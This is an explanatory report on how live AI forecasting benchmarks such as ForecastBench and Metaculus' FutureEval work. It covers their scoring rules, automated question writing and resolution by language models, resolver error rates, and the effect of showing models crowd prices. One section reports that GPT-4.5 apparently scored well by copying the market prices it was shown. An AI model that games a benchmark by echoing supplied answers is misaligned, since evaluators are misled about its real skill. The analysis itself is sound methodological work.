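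The Institute publishes the uploaded forecasts a day later, so outsiders can check that a forecast came before the event. A program then resolves the questions it can each night and updates the scores. In Karger and colleagues' design, the dates for dataset questions range from 7 days to 10 years ahead, so the first results arrive after about a week.

A new system first appears on ForecastBench's preliminary board once at least 225 dataset questions have resolved. This typically takes about ten days, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a post from July 2026. The main leaderboards, which give equal weight to dataset and market questions, add a system only after 50 days, because the Institute found that a reliable estimate takes about that long. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 made its first forecasts in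 the round of 31 August 2025 and was due on the leaderboard on 20 October.

The Institute says its stability analysis suggests that the early rankings are robust. Good Judgment is more sceptical in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models stood above the superforecasters' median on the preliminary board, but by mid-April three of them had fallen below it as more questions resolved. Good Judgment sells the work of superforecasters, so it has an interest in the matter. The drop is weak evidence against the ranking as a whole, since models close to the median can cross it after tiny changes in their scores. Good Judgment has a stronger objection, which is that the preliminary board leaves out market questions. Dataset questions suit language models unusually well because they come with long histories and clear base rates.

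Some of these rules may change. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute planned that autumn to collect new forecasts from superforecasters (who had last taken part in 2024), update the dataset questions, and add quantile questions. Forecasters answer a quantile question with a number instead of a probability, such as the weekly change in Apple's share price that they think has a 95% chance of not being exceeded.

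### Who may use what

ForecastBench has two main leaderboards. The baseline leaderboard tracks how fast the models themselves improve, so it tests them as their developers ship them, with a standard prompt and no search engine, extra training or crowd price. The tournament leaderboard allows any method, including search, fine-tuning and averaging several models, and its question set includes the crowd price. A high rank there may reflect the engineering around a model as much as the model itself.

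Entrants sometimes leave questions out because their software crashes or the questions look hard. According to *The copier line*, ForecastBench enters 0.5 for each missing forecast, and a system must forecast at least 95% of the questions to appear on the board. A skipped question therefore scores 0.25. If a system averages 0.10 on the questions it answers and misses the permitted 5%, its score worsens to 0.1075 (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.25). This increase of 0.0075 is nearly half the gap between superforecasters and the best AI systems in early 2026.

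### FutureEval and MiniBench

Metaculus' live benchmark, FutureEval, has a similar split. For its model leaderboard, Metaculus runs all major models on most of its open questions with one fixed prompt. Each model must write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to No, and one that leads to Yes before it gives a probability. Unlike the models on ForecastBench's baseline board, these models receive a summary of current news, and each submission combines five forecasts, according to Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026). A model can therefore rank differently on the two boards without either ranking being wrong.

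The leaderboard counts only forecasts from a model's first year, because the model's knowledge becomes outdated. Metaculus cites Daily Oracle, a backtest in which models' performance on true/false questions fell by 21.5% over four years. News summaries reduce this loss but do not eliminate it.

Metaculus holds a tournament three times a year for forecasting programs, or bots, entered by developers. It has $50,000 in prizes and 300 to 500 questions per season. Metaculus staff write many of the questions by hand, and some require a number or a choice among several options. When the series began in 2024, each question stayed open for 24 hours, no crowd forecast was shown, and only each bot's last forecast before the question closed counted, according to *Announcing the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*. Metaculus also pays professional forecasters to answer about a hundred of each season's questions,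 and hides their answers so that bots can't copy them.

Metaculus handles missing forecasts differently from ForecastBench. It ranks bots by the sum of their peer scores, which measure how much better a bot did on each question than the other entrants. A skipped question adds zero, the same as an average performance. In the spring 2026 season, Metaculus found that a bot called futuresearch had an average score good enough for the top five, but it finished 41st because it had answered only 51 of 297 questions. The rule discourages strong bots from skipping questions, but a weak bot would gain by skipping any question on which it would probably do worse than the other entrants.

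In a season-long tournament, bot makers wait a long time to find out whether a change to their bot helped. Metaculus' *MiniBench* is a smaller tournament that takes about two weeks, with around 60 questions that a program writes and resolves. Metaculus says it gives up some length and diversity in the questions to get this speed, and expects noisier results. In a survey of bot makers, 54% said MiniBench was valuable for improving their bots.

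Prophet Arena, another live benchmark, can be used to check claims that rest on backtests. The developer Lightning Rod trained Foresight-32B on past events and reported good scores on held-out Metaculus questions, though leakage could have inflated them. Metaculus notes that the model also reached first place in Prophet Arena's live sports ranking. It cannot have remembered those results, but the ranking covers only sports and does not confirm the model's scores on politics or economics.

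### What the waiting costs

The spring 2026 season of FutureEval opened on 7 January and stopped adding questions on 15 April. The last question resolved in May, and Metaculus published its main analysis in September. The summer season started on 18 May, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported on it on 1 December. By then developers had replaced many of the models in it. ForecastBench is quicker, but a 50-day wait is still long for a developer choosing between two versions of a model this week.

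Testers can get live results sooner by asking fewer questions with closer deadlines, but chance then affects the results more. The developers of AIA Forecaster tested it on 64 live markets between 15 and 26 August 2025, and said that was too few to distinguish its accuracy from the market's. If the difference between two systems' Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, the margin of error on the average difference is about 0.04 with 60 independent questions and about 0.013 with 500. The margin with 60 questions is more than twice the gap between superforecasters and the best AI systems in early 2026. Real questions are often related, for example when several depend on the same war, so the true margins are wider.

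Developers also cannot test a new model live on a question that has already resolved, and ForecastBench does not let latecomers fill in old rounds. Anyone can download the archived forecasts and score them again, but nobody can rerun the same system under the same conditions, because the web now contains the outcome and later commentary. A developer who wants to know whether a new search tool helps has to enter the bot twice in the same round, once with the tool and once without. Metaculus compared search services this way over three seasons in 2025, which took most of the year. The best service changed from season to season, and none had a consistent advantage.

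Systems that enter a refreshed benchmark months apart answer different questions. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and shares no ForecastBench questions with the superforecasters, who made their forecasts in July 2024. They can only be compared indirectly, using other models' forecasts and an estimate of how hard each question was.

The scores also depend heavily on near-term questions. For the round of 28 September 2025, the 50 days ended on 17 November. By then the question about McIntosh's record on 28 October could count, but the one about riots up to late December could not. The Mars question could have resolved by then only if somebody had landed. Halawi and colleagues corrected for the same imbalance in their backtest. It fades as the remaining deadlines pass, which takes years for some questions. Until then, a high place on the board is evidence of skill at forecasting the next few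 weeks, but little evidence of skill at forecasting the next decade.

### Events that are nearly decided

A question can still be open when there is almost nothing left to forecast. Another market question in the September round was whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties between 2 June and 30 September 2025. Forecasts were due at the end of 28 September, two days before the period ended. A system that could search the news needed only to look up the count so far and consider whether it could reach 100 in those two days.

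Some dataset questions have the same weakness. If the question about riots in the Philippines resolves only 7 days after the forecast is due, 23 of the 30 days it covers are already over by the due date. A system that fetches newer figures also has a large advantage over one that relies on the old value in the prompt.

Nearly decided questions change what the score measures, although they don't involve leakage. Systems with good search all score close to zero on them, which makes those systems harder to tell apart, while a model without search does worse because it lacks the news. If a fifth of the questions are nearly decided and two systems with good search differ by 0.020 on the rest, their overall scores differ by only 0.016.

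Looking things up can also mislead bots. Bot makers told Metaculus that their bots sometimes mistook an open question for one that had already resolved, and submitted a near-certain forecast. Metaculus now tells its own bots, in their fixed prompt, that the question's criteria "have not yet been satisfied".

A tester could drop every question with a deadline in the next few weeks, but the first results would then come even later. Dropping questions with a crowd price near 0 or 1 would give results sooner, but it would also remove genuine long shots such as the Mars landing, where the difference between 1% and 5% is worth testing.

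## Writing and resolving questions automatically

A live benchmark can use each question only until its answer is public, so it constantly needs new ones. Human tournaments produce them slowly. *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, a post by FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasting tools, counts about 500 resolved questions in four years of the Good Judgment Project, the best-known human tournament. Metaculus has scored about 12,000 in a decade, and many of those came recently from an automated pipeline.

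Five hundred questions are not many for comparing forecasters of similar accuracy. Suppose each event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The first forecaster's expected Brier score is better by only 0.01, because she gains 0.07 on her rival when an event happens and loses 0.13 when it doesn't. Her expected lead reaches twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions.

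Benchmark builders have therefore automated question writing. Their programs fill in templates from data series, turn news articles into questions, or research a topic on the web and draft questions about it. Programs also increasingly determine what happened, and when they get an outcome wrong, forecasts are scored against the wrong answer.

### Templates filled from data series

ForecastBench makes its dataset questions from five sources. It takes data on armed conflict and protests from ACLED, US economic statistics from FRED, share prices from Yahoo Finance, tables such as chess rankings and world records from Wikipedia, and French weather readings from DBnomics, a collection of public statistics.

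Karger and colleagues reprint a question from July 2024 about whether chess player Sarasadat Khademalsharieh's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, would be at least 1% higher on a given later date than on 21 July. A person wrote the template, and the program filled in her name, the dates and her latest rating, 2,489. To resolve the question, the program reads the Wikipedia table again and compares the two ratings. If her rating was still 2,489 on 21 July, she needed about 25 more points.

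This takes little work and leaves almost nothing to interpret. The answer can still change if the source revises its figures, because ForecastBench uses the latest published value.

Many template questions are poor tests of forecasting. The question about the temperature at Abbeville compared eight later dates with 21 July 2024. One was 17 January 2025, when northern France is almost certain to be colder. Another was 21 July 2025, which is about equally likely to be warmer or colder unless 21 July 2024 was unusually hot or cold. A forecaster who did a week's research would do little better than one who looked up the monthly averages.

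Questions made from the same template also tend to resolve the same way. Suppose a template asks whether the temperature at each French weather station will be higher on a later date than on the day forecasts are due. If the due date is unusually warm across France, the answer for most stations will be No. If scores on 50 such questions had a pairwise correlation of 0.2, their average would be about as noisy as the average score on five independent questions. Comparisons between two systems suffer less, since the same warm day affects both. Karger and colleagues assume in their significance tests that questions are independent. They acknowledge that this could overstate the significance of their results, but expect the variety of question sources to keep the problem small.

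Paleka and colleagues object that ForecastBench leans heavily towards conflict statistics. In 2024, ACLED accounted for 3,220 of the 4,375 dataset questions in the bank. The test itself is less imbalanced, because the program draws equally from each source, which keeps ACLED to about a fifth of the dataset questions in a round. However, drawing 50 questions from each source uses nearly all of the DBnomics questions every round, because the bank had only 52.

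In the 2024 design, forecasters also received pairs of questions from the same source and gave the probability that both, one or neither of the events would happen. The 4,375 dataset questions made 5.4 million possible pairs. Pairs test whether a forecaster understands how events are related, but they add no new events.

### Turning news articles into questions

News covers far more subjects than any set of templates. *Daily Oracle*, the source of the question about the body in Detroit, generates questions from six articles a day, three chosen at random and three on hot topics. In the method described by Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, a language model first summarises the new events in each article and drops articles that report none. A stronger model then writes two true/false questions, one with the answer Yes and one with the answer No, and two multiple-choice questions,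 each with three invented wrong options. A cheaper model gives each question up to two points on each of seven criteria, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it was unknown before the article appeared, and whether the wording gives it away. Only questions with at least 13 of the 14 points stay in. This process produced 31,510 questions from articles published between 2020 and 2024.

One question generated from an article is whether a committee of the US House of Representatives would vote *unanimously* by March 2024 to advance a bill that could ban TikTok. Someone writing in February might well have asked only whether the bill would pass the committee. The word "unanimously" probably comes from the article, and the answer is Yes. Another question is whether the key prosecution witness in Donald Trump's hush-money trial would be "someone other than" Michael Cohen. This wording is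 odd unless the writer has an article about Cohen and needs a question with the answer No. Such traces help explain how Paleka and colleagues' small model could answer over 80% of the true/false questions from their wording alone.

The filter also let through a question about how many US states the total solar eclipse of April 2024 would cross. Astronomers publish eclipse paths years in advance, so the question tests knowledge of a published map rather than forecasting skill.

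Dai and colleagues had four people grade 60 questions on the same criteria. The model agreed with the people's average verdict on whether to keep a question 85% of the time. But the people agreed only weakly with each other (0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement), so their average is an unreliable standard. In another check, language models that could read the source article got at most about 90% of the answers right. The remaining errors must come from some mixture of wrong answers in the set, unclear questions and poor reading by the models, but the check can't show how much each contributed.

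*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025), later retitled *Curating the Future*, uses questions that ask for a name or a place instead of a yes or no. One example, with a deadline of 17 July 2025, asks whom Ukraine's parliament will confirm as the next prime minister. The answer, Yulia Svyrydenko, comes from a *Guardian* live blog. A system cannot score 50% by guessing because it has no options to choose from. Another language model judges whether the system's answer matches the correct one.

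The questions were generated mainly as training data, and most of the work went into filtering them. A model wrote three questions for each of about 248,000 articles. A second model rejected 60% of them, most often because the article did not clearly support the answer. It then kept the best question from each article and rewrote any that gave the answer away. Two more filters, for answer type and date, left 52,183 of the original 744,963 questions, or 7%.

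Chandak and colleagues told the writing model not to reveal answers, but over 40% of the questions selected as best still contained the answer word for word in the title, background or rules. Rewriting fixed about 90% of these, and a plain text search caught the rest. A text search can't catch hints, however. The Ukrainian question never mentions Svyrydenko, but it reveals that Ukraine is about to get a new prime minister. That is valuable information for the forecasters, which are given only articles from at least a month before the answer, in this case no later than mid-June.

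Late reporting causes another leak. If a newspaper covers an event three weeks after it happened, a program that relies on the publication date will treat the event as still in the future during those three weeks. For their test set, Chandak and colleagues had a model with a search engine look for the earliest date each answer was public. They also dropped questions that this model could not answer even with search, and reviewed the rest by hand. They kept 302 of the 1,000 questions. The search check removes many bad questions, but it also favours events that the press covered widely and answers on which the two models agree.

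Pipelines that write questions from news articles can supply backtests but not live benchmarks, because the answer is already in the news when the program writes the question. Filtering the questions does not change this, and neither does adding new ones every day, as Daily Oracle does.

### Agents that research, write and check

A program that writes questions before the event has to find out what is still undecided. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline at FutureSearch that did this with agents, here meaning language models that search the web and read pages over several rounds before they answer. From 27 September to 2 October 2025, the pipeline wrote questions that would resolve between 15 October and the end of the year.

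1. It started with 2,500 "seeds", texts that suggest a topic. Of these, 2,000 were news articles from around the world and 500 were revenue forecasts for the companies in the S&P 500 share index. Models asked for topics without a seed tended to repeat themselves.
2. For each seed, an agent searched the web and proposed up to seven rough questions. In earlier trials without search, models asked things like whether a space mission would launch by the end of 2025 when its organisers had already moved it to 2026.
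3. Another agent turned each of the 14,073 rough questions into a full one, with definitions, a start and end date, a time zone and a source that would exist on the last day. Its instructions also told it to move numerical thresholds to wherever the outcome was most uncertain.
4. Separate agents graded each question on its quality, on its clarity and on whether an agent would be able to find the answer later. Only questions with the top grade on all three passed.
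5. A program grouped questions with similar wording and removed duplicates, which left 1,499.

One of the surviving questions is whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related people or organisations to its main sanctions list, under either of two specified executive orders, between 15 October and 31 December 2025 (UTC). No template would have produced this question, and because the agent wrote it before anyone knew the answer, it does not obviously give the answer away.

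Another agent made a quick forecast for each question. Bosse and colleagues had planned to drop questions with forecasts below 2% or above 98% as trivial, but found so few that they kept them.

They resolved the questions in January 2026, again with agents. Three copies of Gemini 3 Pro, one of them with a different prompt, searched for each answer, and Claude Opus 4.5 served as a tiebreaker on the 131 questions where the copies disagreed. 436 questions resolved Yes and 1,058 resolved No. The system annulled the other five, declaring them impossible to decide.

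FutureSearch has since made more question sets. The latest, BTF-3, has 1,907 questions, of which 392 have numeric answers, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

### How often the questions and answers were sound

Bosse and colleagues report that about 96% of the questions were verifiable and unambiguous and that the system resolved about 95% correctly. Both figures come from one expert forecaster, who carefully resolved 100 randomly chosen questions.

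The expert concluded that three of the 100 questions should be annulled because the source named in the rules had not published the data. In one case, this was due to the US government shutdown rather than a mistake by the question writer. The automatic resolver made four errors. It gave two wrong answers, one in each direction, and answered two questions that it should have annulled.

To estimate rates from these counts, Bosse and colleagues first assumed that every rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary good case and one bad one to the sample. The estimated annulment rate is then 4/102, or 3.9%, with a wide 95% interval of 1.1% to 8.4%. The resolver's estimated error rate is 5/102, or 4.9%, with a similarly wide interval of 1.6% to 9.8%. If only wrong answers are counted, and not missed annulments, the same method gives an error rate of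 3/102, or about 3%.

Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions. Bosse and colleagues say that their system does better, and it may, but 8% is within the uncertainty interval for their estimate. The comparison also favors their system, because all of their questions resolved within eleven weeks and had passed a filter for being easy to resolve. Metaculus also takes questions that stay open for years, during which a data source can disappear or a definition can stop making sense.

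In another check in the same paper, outside forecasters rated 149 of the questions and accepted 112 (the paper prints 122, which does not match its own total or percentages). They rejected about a quarter, 25 as trivial or uninteresting and 12 (8%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The 8% does not contradict the 3.9%, because an ambiguous question often resolves without trouble when events turn out to be clear-cut.

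The resolver was weak at annulling questions. If 3% of all the questions needed annulling, it should have annulled about 45, but it annulled five. Gemini 3 Pro alone would have annulled none. According to Bosse and colleagues, Gemini tends to accept a search snippet without checking whether the rules allow that source. One question was whether the US transport department would list certain road-safety grants on its website during the period. Gemini answered from the current page because its "last updated" date fell within the period. Opus 4.5 found archived copies of the page or, with a different prompt, concluded that it could not verify the answer. But the system passed a question to Opus only if the three Gemini agents disagreed, so a mistake that all three made went unchecked.

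All three agents got the Venezuelan sanctions question wrong. The answer was in a database searchable through a form, and most agents were bad at filling in forms at the time. The three searched the web instead and found no reports of such sanctions. A lack of news reports would be excellent evidence that the US had not attacked Greenland, but it is weak evidence about sanctions, because few newspapers cover additions to a sanctions list.

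People make these mistakes too. Paleka and colleagues point to mistaken and disputed resolutions on Polymarket, where real money is at stake. They also cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for an earlier resolver built on the search service Perplexity. Careful human work is also slow. Bosse and colleagues' expert took an average of 13 minutes per question, even with help from AI. At that rate, the whole set would take about 325 hours.

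### What the ranking of models validates

Bosse and colleagues then checked whether better models got better scores. They had one model search the web in late October and write up what it found, and another read this research and give the probability.

| Model giving the forecast | Model doing the research | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | 0.134 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 | 0.155 |
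| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.179 |

Newer and larger models beat older and smaller ones, as expected. When Bosse and colleagues redrew the questions at random 10,000 times, Gemini 3 Pro came first every time. All five models also beat the score of 0.207 that comes from forecasting 29.2%, the overall share of Yes answers, on every question.

Extra research also seemed to improve forecasts. On 500 of the questions, an agent first broke the problem into three to five smaller questions, and GPT-5 forecast those. Gemini 3 Pro's score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. Bosse and colleagues call this significant, but the result is borderline, since the improvement appeared in 94.4% of the random redraws. The extra research was also done two days later, so it may have included fresher news.

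Stronger models did better on these questions, which is good evidence that the questions are not mostly noise. They would not have done better if the outcomes had been random or the recorded answers largely wrong. The result is much weaker evidence that the answers are accurate, because a modest number of random errors would not change the models' ranking.

The ranking also can't show that the questions test forecasting rather than search. The questions covered events from 15 October, but the research took place from 21 to 27 October, so some of the events may already have happened. A stronger model would also do better on those questions, by noticing news of the outcome.

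This seems to have affected some questions. In a follow-up from FutureSearch, *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) removed 82 of the 1,499 questions because of mismatched dates, ambiguity, a risk of wrong resolution or outcomes that people could have known in advance. Gemini 3 Pro's original forecasts score 0.138 on the remaining 1,417, compared with 0.134 on the full set, so the removed questions must have been easy for it, averaging roughly 0.05 to 0.08. The cleaned set that FutureSearch released has 385 Yes answers and 1,027 No answers. If FutureSearch left the other answers unchanged, about six in ten of the removed questions had resolved Yes, which is twice the usual rate. A higher rate would be expected if many of them were about things that had already happened.

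The ranking of models also depends on how they get their research, so there is no single correct ranking for the questions to confirm. Liptay and colleagues tested newer models on the cleaned set. When each model did its own research from a stored copy of the web, Claude Opus 4.6 scored better than Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.131 to 0.143, where lower is better). When both read the same prepared research, Gemini scored better (0.141 to 0.153). Opus was apparently better at finding information and Gemini at judging it. In Bosse and colleagues' table, the Gemini 2.5 models used different research from the rest, so part of their deficit may come from worse searching.

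A more awkward problem is that Gemini 3 Pro was both the top forecaster and the main resolver. If it applies a rule wrongly in the same way in both roles, it records a wrong answer that agrees with its own forecast. Suppose this happened on 2% of the questions, and that Gemini gave the recorded answer 80% while GPT-5 gave it 20%. Gemini would then gain 0.6 on GPT-5 for each of those questions, or 0.012 averaged over all questions. Its lead over GPT-5 is 0.015.

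This is close to a worst case. Many resolution errors come from evidence that appeared after the forecast, and there is no reason to expect the two models to disagree so sharply on exactly those questions. But 100 checked answers are too few to rule it out. Resolving questions with models from a company that has no forecaster in the table would avoid the problem.

### One hurricane season, many questions

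The topics of automatically written questions depend on the seed material they are generated from. More than half of Bosse and colleagues' questions are about regulation, US government, economics or international security, and another 121 are about diplomacy over the war in Gaza. Few are about science or technology, apart from space launches and drug approvals, because the seeds were mostly current news. This selection is partly deliberate, since FutureSearch wanted to ask about consequential events, but the scores are weak evidence of how well a model would forecast, say, progress in battery chemistry.

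The set also contains 84 questions about hurricanes and other extreme weather. Examples include whether the 2025 Atlantic season would have at least 15 named storms, whether it would have at least four major hurricanes, whether its total storm energy would reach a certain level, and whether the US weather agency would call it above normal. A forecaster who was right about how active the season would be would do well on all four.

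To test for variety, Bosse and colleagues had GPT-5.2 compare 180 pairs of questions, each pair from the same topic. It found no duplicates and rated 70% of the pairs completely different. But this measures whether two questions mention the same things, not whether their outcomes depend on each other. One published example is whether Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket would fly a second orbital mission, and another is whether it would launch NASA's ESCAPADE spacecraft. ESCAPADE was the payload on that second flight, so a single launch decided both questions.

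Generated questions can also share a pattern that a system could exploit. Many are about whether a large institution will carry out an announced plan within three months, and Bosse and colleagues noticed that the answer is almost always No, because governments and bodies like the EU are slow. Knowing this is a forecasting skill, up to a point. The models had not fully learned it, since their average forecasts were between 37% and 42% when only 29% of the events happened. A system that lowered all its probabilities would have scored better without knowing more about any particular event.

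### What wrong answers do to the scores

Let *e* be the distance between a forecast and the true outcome, so that the Brier score on that question is *e*². If the resolver records the opposite outcome, the distance becomes 1 − *e*. When a fraction *r* of answers are flipped at random, the expected score is

(1 − *r*)*e*² + *r*(1 − *e*)² = *e*² + *r*(1 − 2*e*).

With 5% of answers flipped, a perfect forecaster, whose *e* is always 0, scores 0.05 instead of 0. A forecaster who always gives 90% to one outcome and is right 90% of the time has an *e* of 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and 0.9 in the tenth, which averages 0.18. Her true score is 0.09, and the errors add 0.05 × (1 − 2 × 0.18) = 0.032, raising it to about 0.122. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 with or without the errors.

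Wrong resolutions therefore cost the best forecasters the most and push everyone's scores closer together. For a well-calibrated forecaster, the formula simplifies to

measured score = *r* + (1 − 4*r*) × true score.

At a 5% error rate, this is 0.05 plus four-fifths of the true score, so a real gap of 0.015 between two systems shows up as 0.012 and takes about 50% more questions to detect. New questions with the same error rate would not lower the 0.05 floor, although FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* describes a benchmark with an endless supply of generated questions as impossible to saturate.

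Random errors in the answers also slightly reward dishonesty. A forecaster who is certain of an outcome, and knows that 5% of the answers are wrong, expects a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.0475 from saying 95% and 0.05 from saying 100%. Paleka and colleagues show that the same thing happens under the logarithmic score, another common measure. Forecasters have much more reason to understate their confidence under that score, because the penalty for being certain and wrong is infinite.

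Real errors are unlikely to be random. When an agent searches for an obscure event and finds nothing, it records No, so it will wrongly record No more often than Yes. Suppose 30% of events happen and the resolver misses one in ten of them. Only 3% of the answers are wrong, but all of these errors favour forecasters who lean towards No. On each missed event, a forecaster who said 30% scores 0.09 instead of 0.49, while one who said 60% scores 0.36 instead of 0.16. Such errors can change the order of two systems as well as shrink the gap between them. Bosse and colleagues' two wrong answers went in opposite directions, but two is far too few to show whether the resolver is biased towards one answer.

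Scores alone do not reveal which of a benchmark's recorded answers are wrong. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), agents did worse than a constant 50% forecast on about a quarter of the 287 questions from a newer pipeline. Liptay and colleagues picked 200 questions that had been hard for Gemini 3 Pro and ran Opus 4.6 eight times on each. On 89 of them, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. They suggest that the agent may have lacked a crucial document, the question may have been too hard, or something unlikely may have happened. A wrong recorded answer would produce the same pattern of forecasts.

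Rechecking only the questions on which every good forecaster was confidently wrong finds errors efficiently, but it corrects the errors that lower the models' scores and leaves those that raise them, so the scores come out too high. Checking a random sample avoids this bias but takes more work. If the error rate is around 5%, estimating it to within two percentage points takes about 460 checked answers, or 100 hours of an expert's time at 13 minutes each.

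## Scoring well by copying the market price

A live benchmark prevents systems from knowing the outcomes in advance, but not from seeing other people's forecasts. Half of the questions in a ForecastBench round come from sites like Manifold and Polymarket, where a crowd has already put a probability on the event. On the tournament leaderboard, each of these questions comes with the crowd price from the day the program built the question set. A system asked whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030 can therefore submit Manifold's price instead of studying launch schedules.

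### GPT-4.5 and the shown price

In October 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had the best score of any model on ForecastBench's market questions, although it was eight months old and the benchmark had added several newer models. Bastani and colleagues, who help run the benchmark, concluded that it was copying the market prices it was shown. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. That alone doesn't prove copying, since a forecaster who always gave half the price would have a correlation of 1. But GPT-4.5 also submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point.

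The price shown to a model is typically ten days old when forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues note that a model could therefore do even better by looking up the current price and copying that.

ForecastBench's original rules made copying especially rewarding. The 2024 design by Karger and colleagues scored forecasts on unresolved market questions by their squared distance from the previous day's crowd price. If the price stayed at 30%, a forecaster who copied it scored a perfect 0, while one with good reasons for saying 10% scored 0.04 until the question resolved. ForecastBench also filled in missing market forecasts with the crowd price, though it now uses 0.5. Karger and colleagues acknowledged that filling in the crowd price might seem too generous, but they did not want entrants to gain an advantage just by scraping the market sites.

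### What a pure copier scores

*The copier line*, which a pseudonymous author posted in August 2026, works out the score of a system that submits the shown price every time. On the tournament board, ForecastBench takes a forecaster's Brier score on each market question and subtracts the Brier score of the market's own price on the day forecasts were due. It averages these differences and adds a constant *C*, the average Brier score of the market over the whole pool of questions. The published score is then

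100 × (1 − √(average difference + *C*)).

On 11 August 2026, *C* was 0.076935. A system that submits the due-date price has an average difference of zero, so it scores 100 × (1 − √0.076935) = 72.26. The shown price is older and less accurate. On 3,175 resolved questions for which both prices are known, its Brier score was 0.0843, compared with 0.0767 for the due-date price. A system that submits the shown price is therefore about 0.0076 behind, and scores

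100 × (1 − √(0.076935 + 0.007594)) = 70.93.

| Forecast on market questions | Brier Index, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cassi, the top AI system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Due-date price, unchanged | 72.26 |
| Shown price, unchanged | 70.93 |
| ForecastBench's baseline models, with the shown price | 68.1 |
| ForecastBench's baseline models, without it | 51.5 |
| Always 50% | 50 |

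These figures are only comparable with others from the same date, because *C* changes as more questions resolve.

The derivation agrees with what the Forecasting Research Institute has published. Bastani and colleagues say that the market's Brier score sets the difficulty of market questions. For the superforecasters' average difference of −0.0173, the formula gives 75.58, and the leaderboard shows 75.6. The Institute also told the author that it uses the due-date price on this board because entrants may use tools, so it expects them to keep up with the latest information.

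The two rows for baseline models come from ForecastBench's own runs, in which the same models answered the same questions with and without the market price. Showing the price improved the score in 29 of 30 runs. Even so, a typical model that was shown the price would have scored better by submitting it unchanged.

The size of this effect is less certain than its direction. Going from 51.5 to 68.1 improves the Brier score by about 0.13. In Karger and colleagues' first results, the price improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on market questions by only 0.026, from 0.133 to 0.107. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint by Vaticinus Research, found a median improvement of 0.033 across 17 models in the same July 2024 round. The analyses' different sets of questions and models don't obviously explain a fourfold difference.

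### Testing 527 entries against the market

*The copier line* also tests whether chance could explain each entry's difference from the market. The test covers the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions. For each entry, the author redrew its questions at random 2,000 times to see how much the average difference varied.

After a correction for running so many tests, 442 of the 527 entries did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better. The correction matters because an entry with no real advantage has a 2.5% chance of appearing to beat the market. The author estimates that about 90 entries could be level with the market, so about two should appear to beat it by luck. Without the correction, two entries did significantly better than the market, Cassi and the superforecasters.

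The post compares each forecast with the due-date price, which is ten days newer than the price entrants were shown and which none of them received with the questions. It therefore doesn't quite test the claim that the 442 did worse than the price they were shown. A perfect copier of the shown price would also tend to lose this test. A fairer comparison is with the copier's score of 70.93, which 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries (75%) do not beat. Most entries still add nothing to the price in their prompt, but the result is less lopsided than 442 to 0.

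The author argues that Cassi and the superforecasters should be tested without the correction, because other people had singled them out beforehand. On that test both beat the due-date price, with p-values of 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters. Skipping the correction is reasonable for the superforecasters, who qualified through their records in other tournaments, but less so for Cassi. The Forecasting Research Institute drew attention to Cassi in July because it ranked first on this leaderboard, so it was chosen based on largely the same results that the test used. The superforecasters' evidence comes from only 57 resolved questions, on which their Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100.

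### What a forecast adds to the price

A forecaster can have a worse score than the market and still know something the market doesn't, as Halawi and colleagues' system apparently did.

The Vaticinus preprint measures how much a forecast adds to the market price. It fits one statistical model that predicts outcomes from the price alone and another that uses both the price and the forecast, then compares how much probability each assigns to what happened. If the forecast only repeats the price, the second model does no better. The measure is the second model's average gain over the first in the logarithm of that probability, minus the small gain that any extra input produces by chance.

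Across 25 rounds and 370,972 forecasts from models that ForecastBench ran itself, the average gain was 0.0012. This means that combining a model's forecast with the market price raised the probability assigned to the actual outcome by about a tenth of a percent. For superforecasters, the gain was 0.091, or nearly 10%. The models' gain did not grow between GPT-3.5 and the GPT-5 generation, even though the newer models are far more capable in other ways.

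The human figure comes from 23 superforecasters in a single round. When the preprint scored both groups on the same 56 questions, the gap was 0.087, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.177. Some of the superforecasters' gain may come from correcting known biases in market prices, such as overpriced long shots, which takes no special knowledge of the event. The preprint reports a market Brier score of 0.131 on the human questions, much worse than the 0.100 in *The copier line*. Using prices from different days may explain part of the difference. The superforecasters beat the market by 0.044 on the preprint's figure and by 0.017 on the figure in *The copier line*.

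The near-zero result for models applies mainly to those using ForecastBench's standard prompts. Outside teams' systems, many of which do their own research, averaged 0.0040. This hints that research adds something, but the average falls to about zero without their best round. Vaticinus Research also develops forecasting systems, so it has a stake in the findings.

### Resemblance does not prove copying

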